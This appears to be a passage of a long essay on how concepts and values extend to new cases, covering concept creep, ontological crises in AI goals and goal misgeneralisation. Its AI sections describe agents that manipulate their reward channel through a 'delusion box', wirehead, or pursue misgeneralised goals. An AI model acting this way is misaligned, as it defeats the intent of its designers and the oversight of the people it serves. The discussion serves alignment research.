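They compared thirteen scoring rules. Ten scored each classifier by how many of the *k* nearest nouns went with it, with *k* from 1 to 10. The others were the prototype rule, the exemplar rule with *s* fixed at 1, and the exemplar rule with *s* fitted to data from earlier years. They ran each rule twice, once weighting all classifiers equally and once favoring those that already went with many different nouns.

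Random guessing among the 127 classifiers was right 1.6% of the time, and always choosing the most popular classifier, the one with the most nouns, was right 29.6% of the time. The exemplar rule with *s* at 1 and the popularity advantage did best, ahead of the prototype rule and all the voting rules. Some of its errors were reasonable, such as giving "merger" a classifier for events where Chinese writers had used one for business transactions.

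This result is only modest evidence against prototypes, because the prototype model was very simple and a richer one might do better. Habibi and colleagues also acknowledge that their embeddings do not adequately capture the kind of link Lakoff described. For example, an injection belongs with pencils because of the instrument a doctor uses, which is a relation between things rather than an overall resemblance.

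They also ran a simulation to see what shape of category each rule produces. It started with three points in a square, one for each category, then added random points one at a time for each rule to label. Over 500 runs, the exemplar rule's categories covered a substantially larger area than the prototype rule's. The categories were smallest in a version where each prototype stayed fixed at its starting point. But the exemplar rule's larger categories were no harder to tell apart than the compact ones that grew around a moving average. A community could therefore keep sorting cases cleanly while its category spread far from where it began.

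Studies of other kinds of words also favor the exemplar model, some more strongly than others. In *Chaining algorithms and historical adjective extension*, Grewal and Xu predicted which new nouns English adjectives would modify between 1850 and 2000, as when "cold" passed from food to people to wars. The exemplar model did best, but by too small a margin for them to draw strong conclusions. *Predicting emergent linguistic compositions through time* (2021) gives an example of how averages can mislead. A supercomputer is unlike most things people wear and most things they store something in, but it is slightly closer to the average of the first group, so the prototype model predicts "to wear a supercomputer".

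In *Word Sense Extension*, Yu and Xu (2023) hid one sense of each of 7,599 English words and tested whether a model could work out which word might express it. For example, a model that knew only the other senses of "arrive", such as arriving at a gate, had to recognise that the word could also describe reaching a conclusion. The exemplar model was right 29% of the time and the prototype model 22%, against 1% for random choice. After the models were trained on how other words had acquired their senses, their scores rose to 38% and 36%, narrowing the gap.

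In 2025 the same pair proposed a compromise. Yu and Xu (2025), in *Infinite Mixture Chaining*, group a category's members into clusters and compare a new item with the centre of each cluster. The model looks for the grouping that minimises

(sum of squared distances from members to their cluster's centre) + λ × (number of clusters)

where λ is the price of remembering one more cluster. If λ is zero, every member is its own cluster, which gives the exemplar model. If λ is very large, there is a single cluster, which gives the prototype model. In the example above, with λ at 2, the cheapest grouping splits A into one cluster at 0.5 and another at 8, and keeps B as one cluster at 5. The new item at 7.5 still joins A, but memory now holds three points instead of six.

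For English verbs, the full exemplar model was less than one percentage point more accurate than the cluster model, although it stored over 32 times as many points. Yu and Xu also compared the models with people's ratings of how much 37 English words had changed in meaning between the early nineteenth century and recent decades. The cluster model's estimates (0.27) and the prototype model's (0.25) correlated weakly with the ratings. The exemplar model's estimates did not correlate with them (−0.01), even though the model was among the best at predicting a word's next use.

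All of these studies concern words in general, not values. A speaker who chooses the wrong classifier sounds odd, but a school that extends "bullying" to a new kind of act may suspend a pupil. A model's prediction also counts as correct if it matches what speakers went on to say, whether or not the extension was a good one. And some extensions depend little on similarity. In the 1920s, writers began to describe alcohol as "illegal" because the United States had banned it, not because it had come to resemble other illegal things. None of Grewal and Xu's models predicted that adjective.

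### Concepts of harm that have widened

In 2016 the psychologist Nick Haslam argued that many concepts of harm had broadened in recent decades, and called this "concept creep". A concept creeps horizontally when people apply it to new kinds of case, and vertically when they apply it to milder ones. *Concept Creep and Psychiatrization* (Haslam, Tse and De Deyne, 2021) illustrates both kinds of creep with bullying, which in the 1970s meant a specific kind of aggression among children.

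| Bullying in the 1970s | Later uses also include | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Among children | Adults at work | Horizontal |
| Intimidation | Exclusion, such as shunning | Horizontal |
| In person | Online | Horizontal |
| Repeated | A single act | Vertical |
| Intentional | Unintentional acts | Vertical |
| Aimed at someone with less power | Aimed at an equal or a superior | Vertical |

Each change keeps most of the original features. But suppose someone forgets, on one occasion, to add an equally senior colleague to an online group. This case matches every right-hand entry and no left-hand entry. People still might not call it bullying, since they may relax one condition only when the others hold. If they did, the original cases of bullying and this one would have as little in common as a sword contest and an injection.

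Evidence from large collections of text supports horizontal creep better than vertical creep. Haslam and colleagues describe a study of about 800,000 psychology abstracts from 1970 to 2018. "Addiction", "bullying", "harassment", "prejudice" and "trauma" all became more frequent, and some of the concepts broadened. "Addiction", for instance, appeared less often with substances and more often with behaviours such as gaming. To detect vertical creep, researchers have checked whether a word now appears in less emotionally intense contexts. *A Multidimensional Framework for Evaluating Lexical Semantic Change with Social Science Applications* (2024) reports mixed findings for anxiety, depression, grief, stress and trauma.

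Psychiatric diagnosis offers a more direct test, because the official criteria are written down. Haslam and colleagues discuss a meta-analysis of studies in which clinicians diagnosed the same people under successive editions of the American diagnostic manual. It found no general loosening of the criteria between 1980 and 2013, although some diagnoses expanded, including autism and attention deficit hyperactivity disorder. Psychiatry may have grown more by adding new disorders than by lowering the threshold for old ones.

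Text collections are also limited because a word can appear in more varied contexts either when people relax its criteria or when new things arise that meet the old ones. For example, a classmate who sends threats every night by text message meets nearly every condition of the 1970s definition. The invention of text messaging made this case possible, and the concept needed little loosening to include it.

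### When clear cases become rare

One possible cause of concept creep is that the worst harms have declined. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, tested whether people widen a category when clear members become scarce. In the first of seven studies, students saw 1,000 dots, one at a time, ranging from very purple to very blue, and said whether each was blue. After 200 dots, the researchers made blue dots rarer for some students. By the end, these students called dots blue that they had earlier called not blue. Students who saw a steady mix did not change how they classified the dots.

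The effect persisted even when the researchers warned people that blue dots would become rarer, told them to be consistent, or offered them money for consistency. When blue dots became more common instead, the category shrank.

Two other studies tested judgments closer to values. In one, participants judged whether computer-generated faces were threatening. As threatening faces became rare, participants began to count milder ones as threats. In the other, participants played members of an ethics board and decided whether to allow 240 proposed scientific studies. As clearly unethical proposals became rare, participants rejected more of the ambiguous ones.

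Levari and colleagues observe that this expansion can hide progress. Suppose a board receives 100 proposals, of which 30 are clearly unethical and 30 are ambiguous. It rejects all the clearly unethical proposals and a fifth of the ambiguous ones, 36 in all. Years later, only 5 proposals are clearly unethical and 50 are ambiguous. The board still rejects all the clearly unethical proposals but now rejects two-fifths of the ambiguous ones, 25 in all. The number of clearly unethical proposals has fallen by five-sixths, while rejections have fallen by less than a third.

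In *'Concept creep' in perceptions of mental illness*, Speerforck, Jürgensen and colleagues (2024) adapted the ethics experiment. They gave 138 students in Germany 240 short statements, such as "A person has few social contacts and tends to withdraw", and asked whether each described part of a mental illness. For about half of the students, the share of statements describing clear symptoms fell from a third to about 4%. As the experiment went on, these students became somewhat more likely than the others to see illness in the statements (an odds ratio of 1.66, p = 0.02). Speerforck and colleagues call the effects small and the study exploratory. They estimate that an experiment of this size would detect such an effect only about 65% of the time, so the result needs replication.

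Rarity can also narrow a category. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) note that in most research on visual search, when targets are rare, people miss a higher proportion of them and become less willing to call an ambiguous item a target. Chaining doesn't explain why "blue" widened in the experiment with the dots. As blue dots become rare, most new dots join the "not blue" category, so a borderline dot has more and more "not blue" neighbours, and the exemplar formula alone would predict that "blue" shrinks. Levari and colleagues suggest that people judge each item against the others they have recently seen. This may contribute to concept creep, but experiments in which each person makes at most 1,000 judgments can't establish why a society's concepts changed over fifty years.

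### Moral learning or loss of meaning?

*Development and validation of the Harm Concept Breadth Scale* (McGrath and Haslam, 2020) describes two views of the growth of harm concepts. One, often associated with the political left, is that society is noticing harms it used to ignore. The other, often associated with the right, is that people are becoming oversensitive and fragile.

The case for seeing a concept's growth as moral learning is that the old boundary often had no good reason behind it. The examples from which people learned the concept may reflect only where they happened to look. The early definition of bullying mentioned children, but that does not show that anyone had considered adults and ruled them out. When people extended "abuse" to severe neglect, they identified children who needed help even though nobody had hit them. Compulsive gambling resembles drug addiction in its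 biology, its course and its response to treatment, and calling it an addiction encouraged research on how to treat it. In such cases, people keep the concept's purpose and correct a mistake about where it applies.

The argument that growth weakens a value concept's meaning starts from the response the concept calls for. If the concept expands to cover milder cases, people will either overreact to those cases or soften their response to all cases, which leaves the severe ones less protected. The philosopher John Tasioulas makes a related argument about human rights, which he understands as rights that governments are seldom if ever justified in overriding. He argues that once the list includes useful things such as internet access, people can easily lose the distinctive idea of a right that almost nothing can outweigh.

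Some evidence supports this worry. *Conceptual inflation, communication and understanding, and collective attention* (Kitsik, 2025) cites experiments by Brodie Dakin and colleagues in which people who saw marginal examples of a harm concept viewed the harm as less serious than did people who saw typical ones. A broader concept might also create some of the suffering it describes. *Revisiting the Semantic Severity of Anxiety and Depression* discusses the hypothesis that campaigns about mental illness encourage people to interpret ordinary adversity as illness, which adds to their distress and raises the figures that prompt further campaigns.

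Kitsik thinks that both sides exaggerate the effect of words on thought. Spanish speakers use "dedos" for both fingers and toes but don't confuse them. Someone who applies "sexual harassment" to both a catcall and a manager's threats can still tell the two apart, and someone who uses different terms can still see what they have in common. In Kitsik's view, the label changes how much attention a problem receives. Words such as "harassment" provoke emotion, though sometimes it is disgust or defensiveness, which can make people turn away. They also invoke existing commitments. If a university has promised to act on sexual harassment, its head must deal with whatever falls under that term, whether or not the word stirs any feeling. Attention and money are limited, so a dispute about the word is often a dispute about which problems deserve priority. This explains why people's views on broad concepts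 vary with the topic. Some progressives who welcome a broad concept of harassment object to a broad concept of "cancellation", and some conservatives do the reverse.

This account largely explains why these debates are heated, but it understates the harm a broad category can do in a rule. In conversation, a speaker can add "mild" or "severe". But unless someone rewrites it to distinguish degrees, a policy that prescribes suspension for bullying applies to everything the word covers, so a pupil faces suspension for mild bullying even if everyone can tell it from the severe kind.

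The two sides also differ over whether a harm concept should depend on how common other harms are. Levari and colleagues contrast ripe fruit with assault. When yellow bananas run out, a shopper can sensibly start to count speckled ones as ripe, but a police officer should not start to count jaywalking as assault because violent crime has fallen. Kitsik's proposal makes concepts of harm more like ripeness. Once a society has largely ended the worst forms of workplace harassment, it can set a new goal and widen the term to match. That is reasonable if people use the term to mark what most needs attention now, but it is a poor way to use a term that determines guilt or punishment, because a person's act does not become worse when other people behave better. A society can avoid this conflict by keeping the standard for guilt fixed while it moves its attention to lesser harms.

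The cause of a change in a concept can therefore be a reason to doubt the change. Participants on the mock ethics board began to reject ambiguous proposals without learning anything new about them. Their later verdicts may still have been right, since they could have been too lenient at the start, but the mix of proposals gave them no reason to think so.

### Why small steps do not settle the matter

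Each case in a chain can closely resemble the one before it even when the last case is nothing like the first. With *s* at 1, two points 0.5 apart have a similarity of 0.78, but sixteen such steps lead from 0 to 8, and the similarity between those two points is effectively zero. So although people often defend an extension by pointing out how little it differs from the last one, this doesn't show that it resembles the original case. Such a chain could describe people slowly discovering that a harm is more widespread than they thought, or slowly forgetting what a word was for.

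Words can narrow as well as broaden. *Semantic changes in harm-related concepts in English* gives the example of "meat", which comes from an Old English word for food in general. If close resemblance to the last accepted case were always enough to justify extending a concept, close resemblance to the last rejected case would always be enough to justify narrowing it. A borderline case usually resembles both, so resemblance alone often can't settle whether the concept should cover it.

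The same rule can classify the same items differently depending on the order in which they arrive. For example, two new items at 7 and 7.5 could be added to the earlier categories A and B, with *s* at 1. If 7.5 arrives first, it joins A, as before, and 7 then joins A because it is close to 7.5 (1.15 for A against 0.39 for B). If 7 arrives first, it narrowly joins B (0.39 for B against 0.37 for A), and 7.5 then joins B too (0.89 for B against 0.78 for A).

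Two neighbouring schools that decide each incident by its nearest precedent could diverge in the same way if they faced the same incidents in a different order, even if each decision departed only slightly from precedent. The order of events doesn't justify punishing a pupil at one school and excusing a pupil at the other. To find out which school has gone wrong, if either has, someone must ask whether what each pupil did warrants the response that bullying calls for.

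## Can a value be translated when the picture of the world changes?

A school that widens its idea of bullying still describes the world in the old terms, as pupils and teachers and what they do to one another. Sometimes the terms change too. An ontology is the set of objects and states that an agent, human or artificial, uses to describe the world. A new ontology may leave out the thing the agent valued.

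Peter de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, describes an agent that knows only classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region of space at a particular temperature. Its programmers defined temperature by the movement of atoms. The agent then adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects and may not appear at all. Its goal is a utility function, a rule that gives each state of the world a number for how desirable it is. The function is defined only for states in the old ontology, but the agent now represents the world in a new one. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis, which the agent has to resolve before it can plan anything.

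### A map from the new states to the old

De Blanc's solution applies to finite-state models. At each step the agent acts, the world enters one of a finite number of hidden states, and the agent receives an observation that depends on that state. The model consists of a table Tˣ for each action *x*, which gives the probability of moving from any state to any other, and a table A, which gives the probability of each observation in each state. A subscript 0 marks the old ontology and a subscript 1 the new one.

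The agent needs a map φ (phi) from new states to old ones. The map is stochastic, which means that it gives each new state a probability distribution over old states instead of a single partner. The agent then values a new state *j* at the average utility of the old states it maps to:

translated utility of *j* = Σ U(*i*) · φ(*i*, *j*), added up over every old state *i*

Mathematicians write this as U ∘ φ, or "U composed with phi". If a new state maps to an old state worth 1 with probability 0.7 and to one worth 0 with probability 0.3, its translated utility is 0.7.

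De Blanc sets three conditions on φ:

- It should depend only on the structure of the two models, not on how anyone has labelled their states.
- If the models are isomorphic, meaning identical apart from their labels, φ should pair each state with its exact counterpart.
- If the models are nearly isomorphic, φ should come close to such a pairing.

The last condition matters most. De Blanc defends it by arguing that both ontologies model the same reality, so both should resemble that reality and therefore each other.

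To find φ, he adds a map in the other direction, φ⁻¹, which need not be a true inverse, and checks how well each model can stand in for the other. The agent can translate a new state into old terms with φ, use the old model to predict the result of action *x*, and translate the prediction back with φ⁻¹. This prediction, φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ, should be close to the new model's direct prediction, T₁ˣ. In the same way, φT₁ˣφ⁻¹ should be close to T₀ˣ. The models should also predict similar observations, so A₀φ should be close to A₁, and A₁φ⁻¹ to A₀.

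De Blanc measures closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is a standard measure of how badly one probability distribution, Q, approximates another, P:

D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(*i*) · log(P(*i*) / Q(*i*))

It is zero when the two agree, grows as Q gives low probability to things that are likely under P, and becomes infinite if Q rules out something that P allows. For a pair of tables, de Blanc adds up the divergences of their columns. The agent should choose the φ and φ⁻¹ that minimise

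Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹)

(The printed formula has an extra matrix in each observation term, but the sizes of the tables then fail to match, and de Blanc's prose describes the terms as they stand above.)

In an early online discussion, *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents’ Value Systems by Peter de Blanc*, one reader asked why de Blanc had chosen this measure, since D(P ‖ Q) generally differs from D(Q ‖ P). De Blanc does not defend the choice in the paper, but the sum as a whole is symmetric between the two ontologies, because swapping the subscripts, and φ with φ⁻¹, leaves it unchanged.

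### Four places that turn out to be five

De Blanc tested the method on an agent in a corridor. The agent believes the corridor has four places, and its goal is to stand at the right end. It can step left or right, and a step into an end wall leaves it where it is. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Then it discovers the corridor has five places.

No translation can be perfect here, because three steps take the agent from one end to the other in the old model and four in the new one. De Blanc searched for φ by hill climbing, which starts from random numbers and keeps making small improvements. The search can get stuck on a mediocre answer, so he ran it ten times and kept the best result:

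| New place | Old place 1 | Old place 2 | Old place 3 | Old place 4 | Translated utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.503 | 0.496 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The agent should still stand at the right end, as most people would expect. De Blanc allows that it might conceivably stop one step short because the corridor is longer than it thought.

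This goal was easy to translate because the right end looks different from everywhere else. If the agent had wanted to stand in old place 2 instead, the same φ would make new place 2 worth 1 and new place 3 worth about 0.5. The 0.5 comes only from place 3 being in the middle of the corridor. Whether standing there is half as good, just as good or worthless depends on why the agent wanted old place 2, which the method doesn't take into account.

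De Blanc presents the method as a starting point. He calls it ad hoc, and it needs too much computation for large ontologies. It also assumes that the agent's sensors and possible actions stay the same. Another reader in the online discussion thought the search for a specific algorithm was "doomed or at least highly premature" because choosing an ontology raises so many philosophical problems.

### A patient who only looks unconscious

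The more serious problem arises when the method works as intended. For example, a robot that gives anaesthetics might have an ontology in which a patient is either moving or still. Its programmers gave "still" a utility of 1 and "moving" a utility of 0, because patients who can feel an operation usually move. The robot can give drug A, drug B or nothing. In its model, either drug makes the patient still, and without a drug the patient moves.

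The programmers then install a better model. Both drugs also paralyse the muscles, so a still patient may be unconscious, or may be awake and in pain. One in ten still patients is awake after drug A, and one in a hundred after drug B. (The numbers are invented.) The robot's sensors detect only movement, and its next action has the same effects whether the still patient is unconscious or awake.

| New state | Old state under φ | Translated utility |
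|---|---|---|
| Moving | Moving | 0 |
| Still and unconscious | Still | 1 |
| Still but awake | Still | 1 |

No other φ fits as well, because giving the awake patient any chance of counting as "moving" would make the translated model predict movement that the new model rules out. So the robot values both kinds of stillness equally and has no preference between the two drugs, although one leaves ten times as many patients awake.

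An agent that learned only from its own sensors might have no reason to separate two states that look and behave alike, which is why the programmers had to supply the new model here. A defender of the method could object that an agent would therefore never make such a distinction. But the failure doesn't depend on the states being exactly alike. If the robot could also measure the pulse, and the awake patient's ran faster, φ would still map that patient to "still", because the patient moves in the only other old state.

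*What's a good ontology?* (2015) suggests why a better model alone may not help. How good a concept is depends on what someone wants to do with it, but their goals depend on the concepts they have for stating them. An agent that wanted to prevent pain would have a strong reason to distinguish the awake patient from the unconscious one, while an agent that only wanted patients to keep still would not.

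The map φ resembles the matching of two stories in structure mapping. De Blanc matches states to preserve which states lead to which, much as a listener matches characters to preserve their relations. Unlike an analogy, φ may divide a state among several partners. The sum that φ minimises does not include the utility function, so an agent that wanted patients to be still would use the same φ as one that wanted them to move. Like φ, structure mapping preserves structure without determining which structure matters to the value, as in the case of the two restaurant bombs.

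### Goals about what the agent perceives

Programmers could try to avoid the problem by defining the goal in terms of what the agent perceives. An agent may replace its whole theory of matter, but its camera still delivers the same kind of signal. Marcus Hutter's theoretical agent AIXI works this way, maximising the numbers that arrive on a reward channel. De Blanc objects that people build agents to change the world, and that a reward is only a proxy for the changes they want. An agent that only maximises reward may manipulate whatever produces it.

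Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, recounts an argument by Ring and Orseau that makes the objection precise. They imagine a "delusion box" that lets an agent alter its observations before receiving them. The agent gets the maximum reward of 1 at every step with the box, and an average of *r*, which is less than 1, without it. If the agent gives probability P to the box's existence, then using it is worth at least P, and not using it is worth at most *r*P + (1 − P). When *r* is 0.8, using the box is worth more once P is above five-sixths, and the agent can become as certain as it likes that the box exists by exploring. Hibbard notes that Ring and Orseau's arguments fall short of complete proofs.

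His own proposal starts with the example of his dogs. He can neither see nor hear them, but he believes they are resting in the kitchen, and he cares whether they are really happy. He judges this from his model of the world, so a device that showed him pictures of happy dogs would give him nothing he wants. An artificial agent could likewise learn a model of its environment and then compute utility from it. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) supports the idea. An agent whose utility depends only on the underlying state of the world has no incentive to delude itself, whereas a utility function based on reward directly favours delusion.

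However, a goal that refers to a learned model is again open to an ontological crisis. The programmers cannot know in advance what the model will contain, so Hibbard has them write specifications, such as descriptions, pictures or sounds, for the agent to match against what it learns. He accepts that a specification may match nothing, in which case the agent fails or keeps looking. He expects the approach to work in the physical world, where designers already know much about what exists, but he supports it with two simple examples and no general proof.

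### An agent that never gives up its ontology

An ontological crisis cannot happen in a standard theoretical design for an agent. The agent starts with a fixed prior, which assigns a probability to every hypothesis it will ever consider, and evidence only moves probability from one hypothesis to another. If every hypothesis describes a world of classical atoms, no evidence can make the agent stop believing in classical atoms, and a goal about atoms always applies.

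Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, an entry in an online reference work, illustrates what could go wrong with an agent that tries to make as much diamond as possible, where diamond means carbon atoms that each bond with four other carbon atoms. If this agent saw the results of quantum experiments, the simplest explanation open to it would be that an enormous computer, built from classical atoms, is simulating quantum physics and feeding the results to the agent's camera. The agent would then try to produce diamond in the world outside the simulation. We can't predict what it would do to our world in the process, and we have no reason to expect that it would make diamonds here.

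So the agent avoids a crisis only in the formal sense that its utility function is still defined for every world it believes possible. Our world is not among them. Arbital observes that the agent would behave exactly like one that accepted quantum physics and valued nothing in a quantum world.

New physics is an extreme case, and the same problem could arise much sooner. A system that finds a more efficient way to represent diamonds internally has also changed its ontology, and a goal defined in terms of the old representation may no longer refer to anything.

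### Finding the valued thing again

People don't seem to need a new goal whenever scientists learn more about what matter is made of. An engineer knows that a wing consists of atoms but thinks about wings when working on lift, and about atoms only when the chemistry matters. If an agent's map of the world had several levels like these, its goal could refer to diamonds at the level where diamonds appear, and a discovery about quarks would not change that level. Arbital presents this as a hope because, according to its entry, there is no known formal theory of how to reason with such maps, even for an agent with unlimited computing power.

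A fuller version of the same text, *Ontology identification*, offers some ways to find a valued thing, such as diamond, after the agent's picture of the world changes. The agent could search by structure, looking for things that bond with four similar things in a tetrahedral arrangement, and repeat the search after every change. That description also fits silicon crystals, so it would have to include carbon's six protons, which makes it depend on protons. The agent could instead look for whatever causes pictures of diamonds, but good glass imitations also cause some pictures of "diamonds".

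When several candidates fit, the text recommends that the agent ask its programmers instead of pursuing a mixture of them all. This is sensible if the agent can find its programmers. But an agent that has learned to recognise programmers as objects made of carbon atoms may be unable to find any once it models the world as quantum fields.

Even a successful search can leave a moral choice. Once the diamond maker learns about protons and neutrons, it can define carbon as any atom with six protons, which includes carbon-14. Or it can also require six neutrons, as in ordinary carbon, which excludes carbon-14 because it has eight. The original goal represented carbon atoms as having no parts, so it doesn't determine which definition to use.

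Arbital compares this with the question of whether a chimpanzee is a person. People learned to value whole human minds. If they redefine "person" in terms of brain regions and mental abilities, the new definition must either include or exclude chimpanzees, which have some of these and lack others. Everyone might agree on all the facts about chimpanzee brains and still disagree about the definition. Whoever rewrites a value in finer terms therefore makes a moral decision, perhaps without noticing. Concept extrapolation, the deliberate extension of a concept across such a change in terms, requires the same decision.

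*Implications of automated ontology identification* is a discussion of whether a program could learn this translation from a limited set of factual questions and answers. One participant asks where the program would get its information about our values, since nobody put any into the data. Another suggests that it comes from assuming that there is a true boundary to find. That assumption may be harmless for diamonds in ordinary settings, but for chimpanzees it takes for granted much of what people disagree about.

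### When a translation must exist

More recent work asks which concepts are safe from a change of ontology in the first place. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, but explain them by different latent variables, which are quantities that an agent infers and does not observe directly. Alice might be a scientist today and Bob a scientist with a theory that nobody has thought of yet. Two conditions matter:

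- **Mediation:** once an agent knows the latent variable, X₁ provides no further information about X₂, so the variable explains everything that connects them.
- **Redundancy:** either part alone is enough to determine the variable.

Wentworth and Lorell assume that Alice's and Bob's variables both satisfy mediation. They prove that Alice can then be certain that her variable is a function of whichever variable Bob uses if and only if hers also satisfies redundancy. They call a variable that meets both conditions a natural latent.

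The proof is short. If X₁ and X₂ each determine Alice's variable, that variable is part of the information they share. Bob's variable accounts for everything they share, so it must determine Alice's. Conversely, Bob can use X₁ itself as his variable, because once X₁ is known, it gives no further information about X₂. He can also use X₂. Alice's variable is a function of Bob's in both cases only if X₁ and X₂ each determine it, which is the redundancy condition.

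Temperature is one of their examples. In a gas that has settled down, any reasonably large portion gives almost the same estimate of the temperature, and once the temperature is known, the details of one portion provide almost no information about a distant one. This applies to the agent in de Blanc's opening example, whose programmers made the mistake of tying its goal to atoms. A quantum theory that accounts for the same behaviour of the gas must contain something from which the agent can calculate the temperature, at least approximately, even if the theory doesn't include atoms.

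The conditions need only hold approximately. Suppose Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes which side came up more often, then repeats the process. The same side usually wins both batches, so the second winner nearly determines the first. The average remaining uncertainty is 0.058 bits, compared with 1 bit for a single fair flip. The theorem then guarantees that anyone who knows the bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the winner.

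Not every pair of observations has a natural latent, and Wentworth and Lorell do not try to prove that the things people value are natural latents. Their guarantee also doesn't solve the anaesthetic robot's problem. The function from Bob's variable to Alice's plays the same role as φ. It recovers the old distinction between moving and still, but it cannot show that a new distinction within "still" deserves any weight. And because the robot's sensors can't detect whether a still patient is awake, the theorem doesn't even guarantee that a rival model with the same predictions would draw that distinction.

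### When the valued thing never existed

All these methods assume that the new picture contains some counterpart to the thing valued. Tegmark (2014), in *Friendly Artificial Intelligence*, imagines an AI with the goal of maximising the number of people whose souls go to heaven. It starts by encouraging compassion and church attendance, then works out how human minds function and discovers that there are no souls. *The Pointers Problem* gives a similar example of someone who values the happiness of ghosts. This person wants the ghosts to be happy, not merely to believe that they are. A helper who adopts the person's picture of the world will make bad predictions, but in a more accurate picture the goal refers to nothing.

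De Blanc's method would still produce an answer, because some φ always fits best, even if it fits badly. A designer could treat a very poor fit as a sign that no counterpart exists and have the agent stop, but someone would have to choose the threshold for stopping.

Tegmark concludes that only goals defined by physical quantities, such as energy, entropy or the arrangement of particles, are sure to stay well defined as an AI learns more, and that we should want none of these goals. This looks too strong, since a goal about De Blanc's atoms did not survive even though atoms are physical. A goal about temperature probably would survive, although temperature is not fundamental. But Tegmark's worry still applies to goals such as "maximise the meaningfulness of human life", for which nobody has found evidence comparable to what we have for temperature.

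People who lose their faith go through something similar, though their crisis is mild in one respect. Their world no longer contains God, but it still contains children, promises and pain, so most of what they cared about needs no translation. People themselves are harder to place in a world that consists only of particles. Arbital suggests that some of the despair this idea causes arises because human feelings respond to our everyday picture of other people, not to a description of atoms, so nothing in that description seems to matter.

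Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* proposes that when something people value turns out to consist of something else, they should by default go on valuing it. Someone who cherishes warmth and learns that heat is the disordered motion of particles has not lost anything, because that motion is what warmth was all along. According to the entry, logic does not force this choice, and a person who stopped caring about warmth altogether would be just as consistent. The entry instead asks people who are still undecided whether they really want to end up valuing nothing. The rule is harder to apply when the old concept splits. If people had valued the "warmth" of both fires and chilli peppers, they would have to decide whether to go on valuing both.

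The Arbital entry treats a mistaken theory differently from a feeling. Suppose a believer holds that an act is right because God commands it, and then stops believing in God. The entry favors going back to the moral feelings behind the theory and working out what they support in a world without God, rather than despairing or obeying the nearest thing to God. Looking for the nearest thing to God would be like deciding to value electricity after learning that heat is not a fluid.

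But going back can also mean losing good moral ideas, as the same entry points out, because some of the best ones came from theories that its readers may now reject. The belief that God created all human souls equal helped to turn people against slavery. A former believer who discards every conclusion that depended on God, and starts again from untutored feeling, might not come to believe in equality again.

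## Can a machine find the intended meaning of a goal in a setting it was not trained on?

A goal can become unclear simply because features that used to occur together no longer do (splintering), even without a change as deep as a loss of faith or the arrival of quantum physics. Franklin and colleagues, including the AI researcher Stuart Armstrong, call it "value splintering" when a goal that rests on those features stops making sense as a result. In their example, a police AI that identifies death by a stopped heart arrests heart transplant surgeons. As a remedy, they propose concept extrapolation, which extends a concept to the new setting while preserving as much of its meaning as possible.

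They expect almost every goal to need this, because they regard human concepts as bundles of correlated features, and a learner may pick the wrong feature. One medical program seemed to detect collapsed lungs in X-rays but had learned to detect the chest drains that doctors insert to treat them. Such a program is least reliable for untreated patients, who most need a diagnosis.

In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, a podcast interview, Armstrong puts such changes on one scale. At one end, someone paints a car a new colour and it is obviously still a car. At the other end, an agent adopts a new ontology and it may be quite unclear what its old goal refers to. The experiments so far lie in between, because all the old features are still present but no longer point to the same answer.

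### A coin at the end of the level

The standard demonstration uses CoinRun, a simple video game. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained an agent to play it by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward. The agent starts at the left of a level, must avoid enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward only for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers put it in random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level.

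They call this goal misgeneralisation. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, give a compact definition. Let R be the intended reward, and let an agent's policy be its rule for choosing actions. The agent misgeneralises its goal if there is some other reward, R′, such that

in training: agent's policy ≈ best policy for R′ ≈ best policy for R

in the new setting: agent's policy ≈ best policy for R′, but not ≈ best policy for R

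In CoinRun, R gives 1 when the agent first touches the coin, and R′ gives 1 when it first reaches the right-hand end. An agent that fell into every pit in the new levels would not fit the definition, because it would also fail at R′. The reward was specified correctly, since it rewarded only touching the coin, and the agent later scored badly on that same reward.

An observer who sees only the agent's behaviour has to guess what R′ is, and more than one guess may fit. The CoinRun agent has one part that chooses actions and another that estimates how much reward is still to come. The estimates were highest when the agent stood against the end wall, and a coin being in view made no discernible difference, so R′ might have been "reach the wall". But when Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable, the agent walked through it all 114 times it got there, as if R′ were "go right". The two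 parts had generalised differently from the same training.

In another of their experiments, the agent learned to find a yellow line in a maze and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. Whether that was a mistake depends on whether its designers cared about colour or shape, and the training levels contained no information about which.

### Adding the missing cases

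The obvious remedy is to vary the coin's position during training. Langosco and colleagues found that placing it at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the error. Varying other features was not enough. The original levels already differed in layout and obstacles, which taught the agent to cope with new layouts, but the coin was always at the end of the level. In a maze where the cheese lay somewhere in a region near one corner, the agent still used the corner as a guide unless the region was quite large.

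Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, prove that a few training levels that separate the intended goal from a wrong one may not be enough. Suppose an agent is meant to reach the cheese, each level is worth between 0 and 1, and training stops once the agent's average is within 0.02 of the best possible. If the cheese is away from the corner in one level in a hundred, an agent that always runs to the corner loses at most 0.01 on average, so training can stop with that agent. The theorem shows only that this can happen, but it did happen in two of the three simple grid games they tested, where ordinary training produced the wrong goal until roughly 10% of the levels separated it from the right one.

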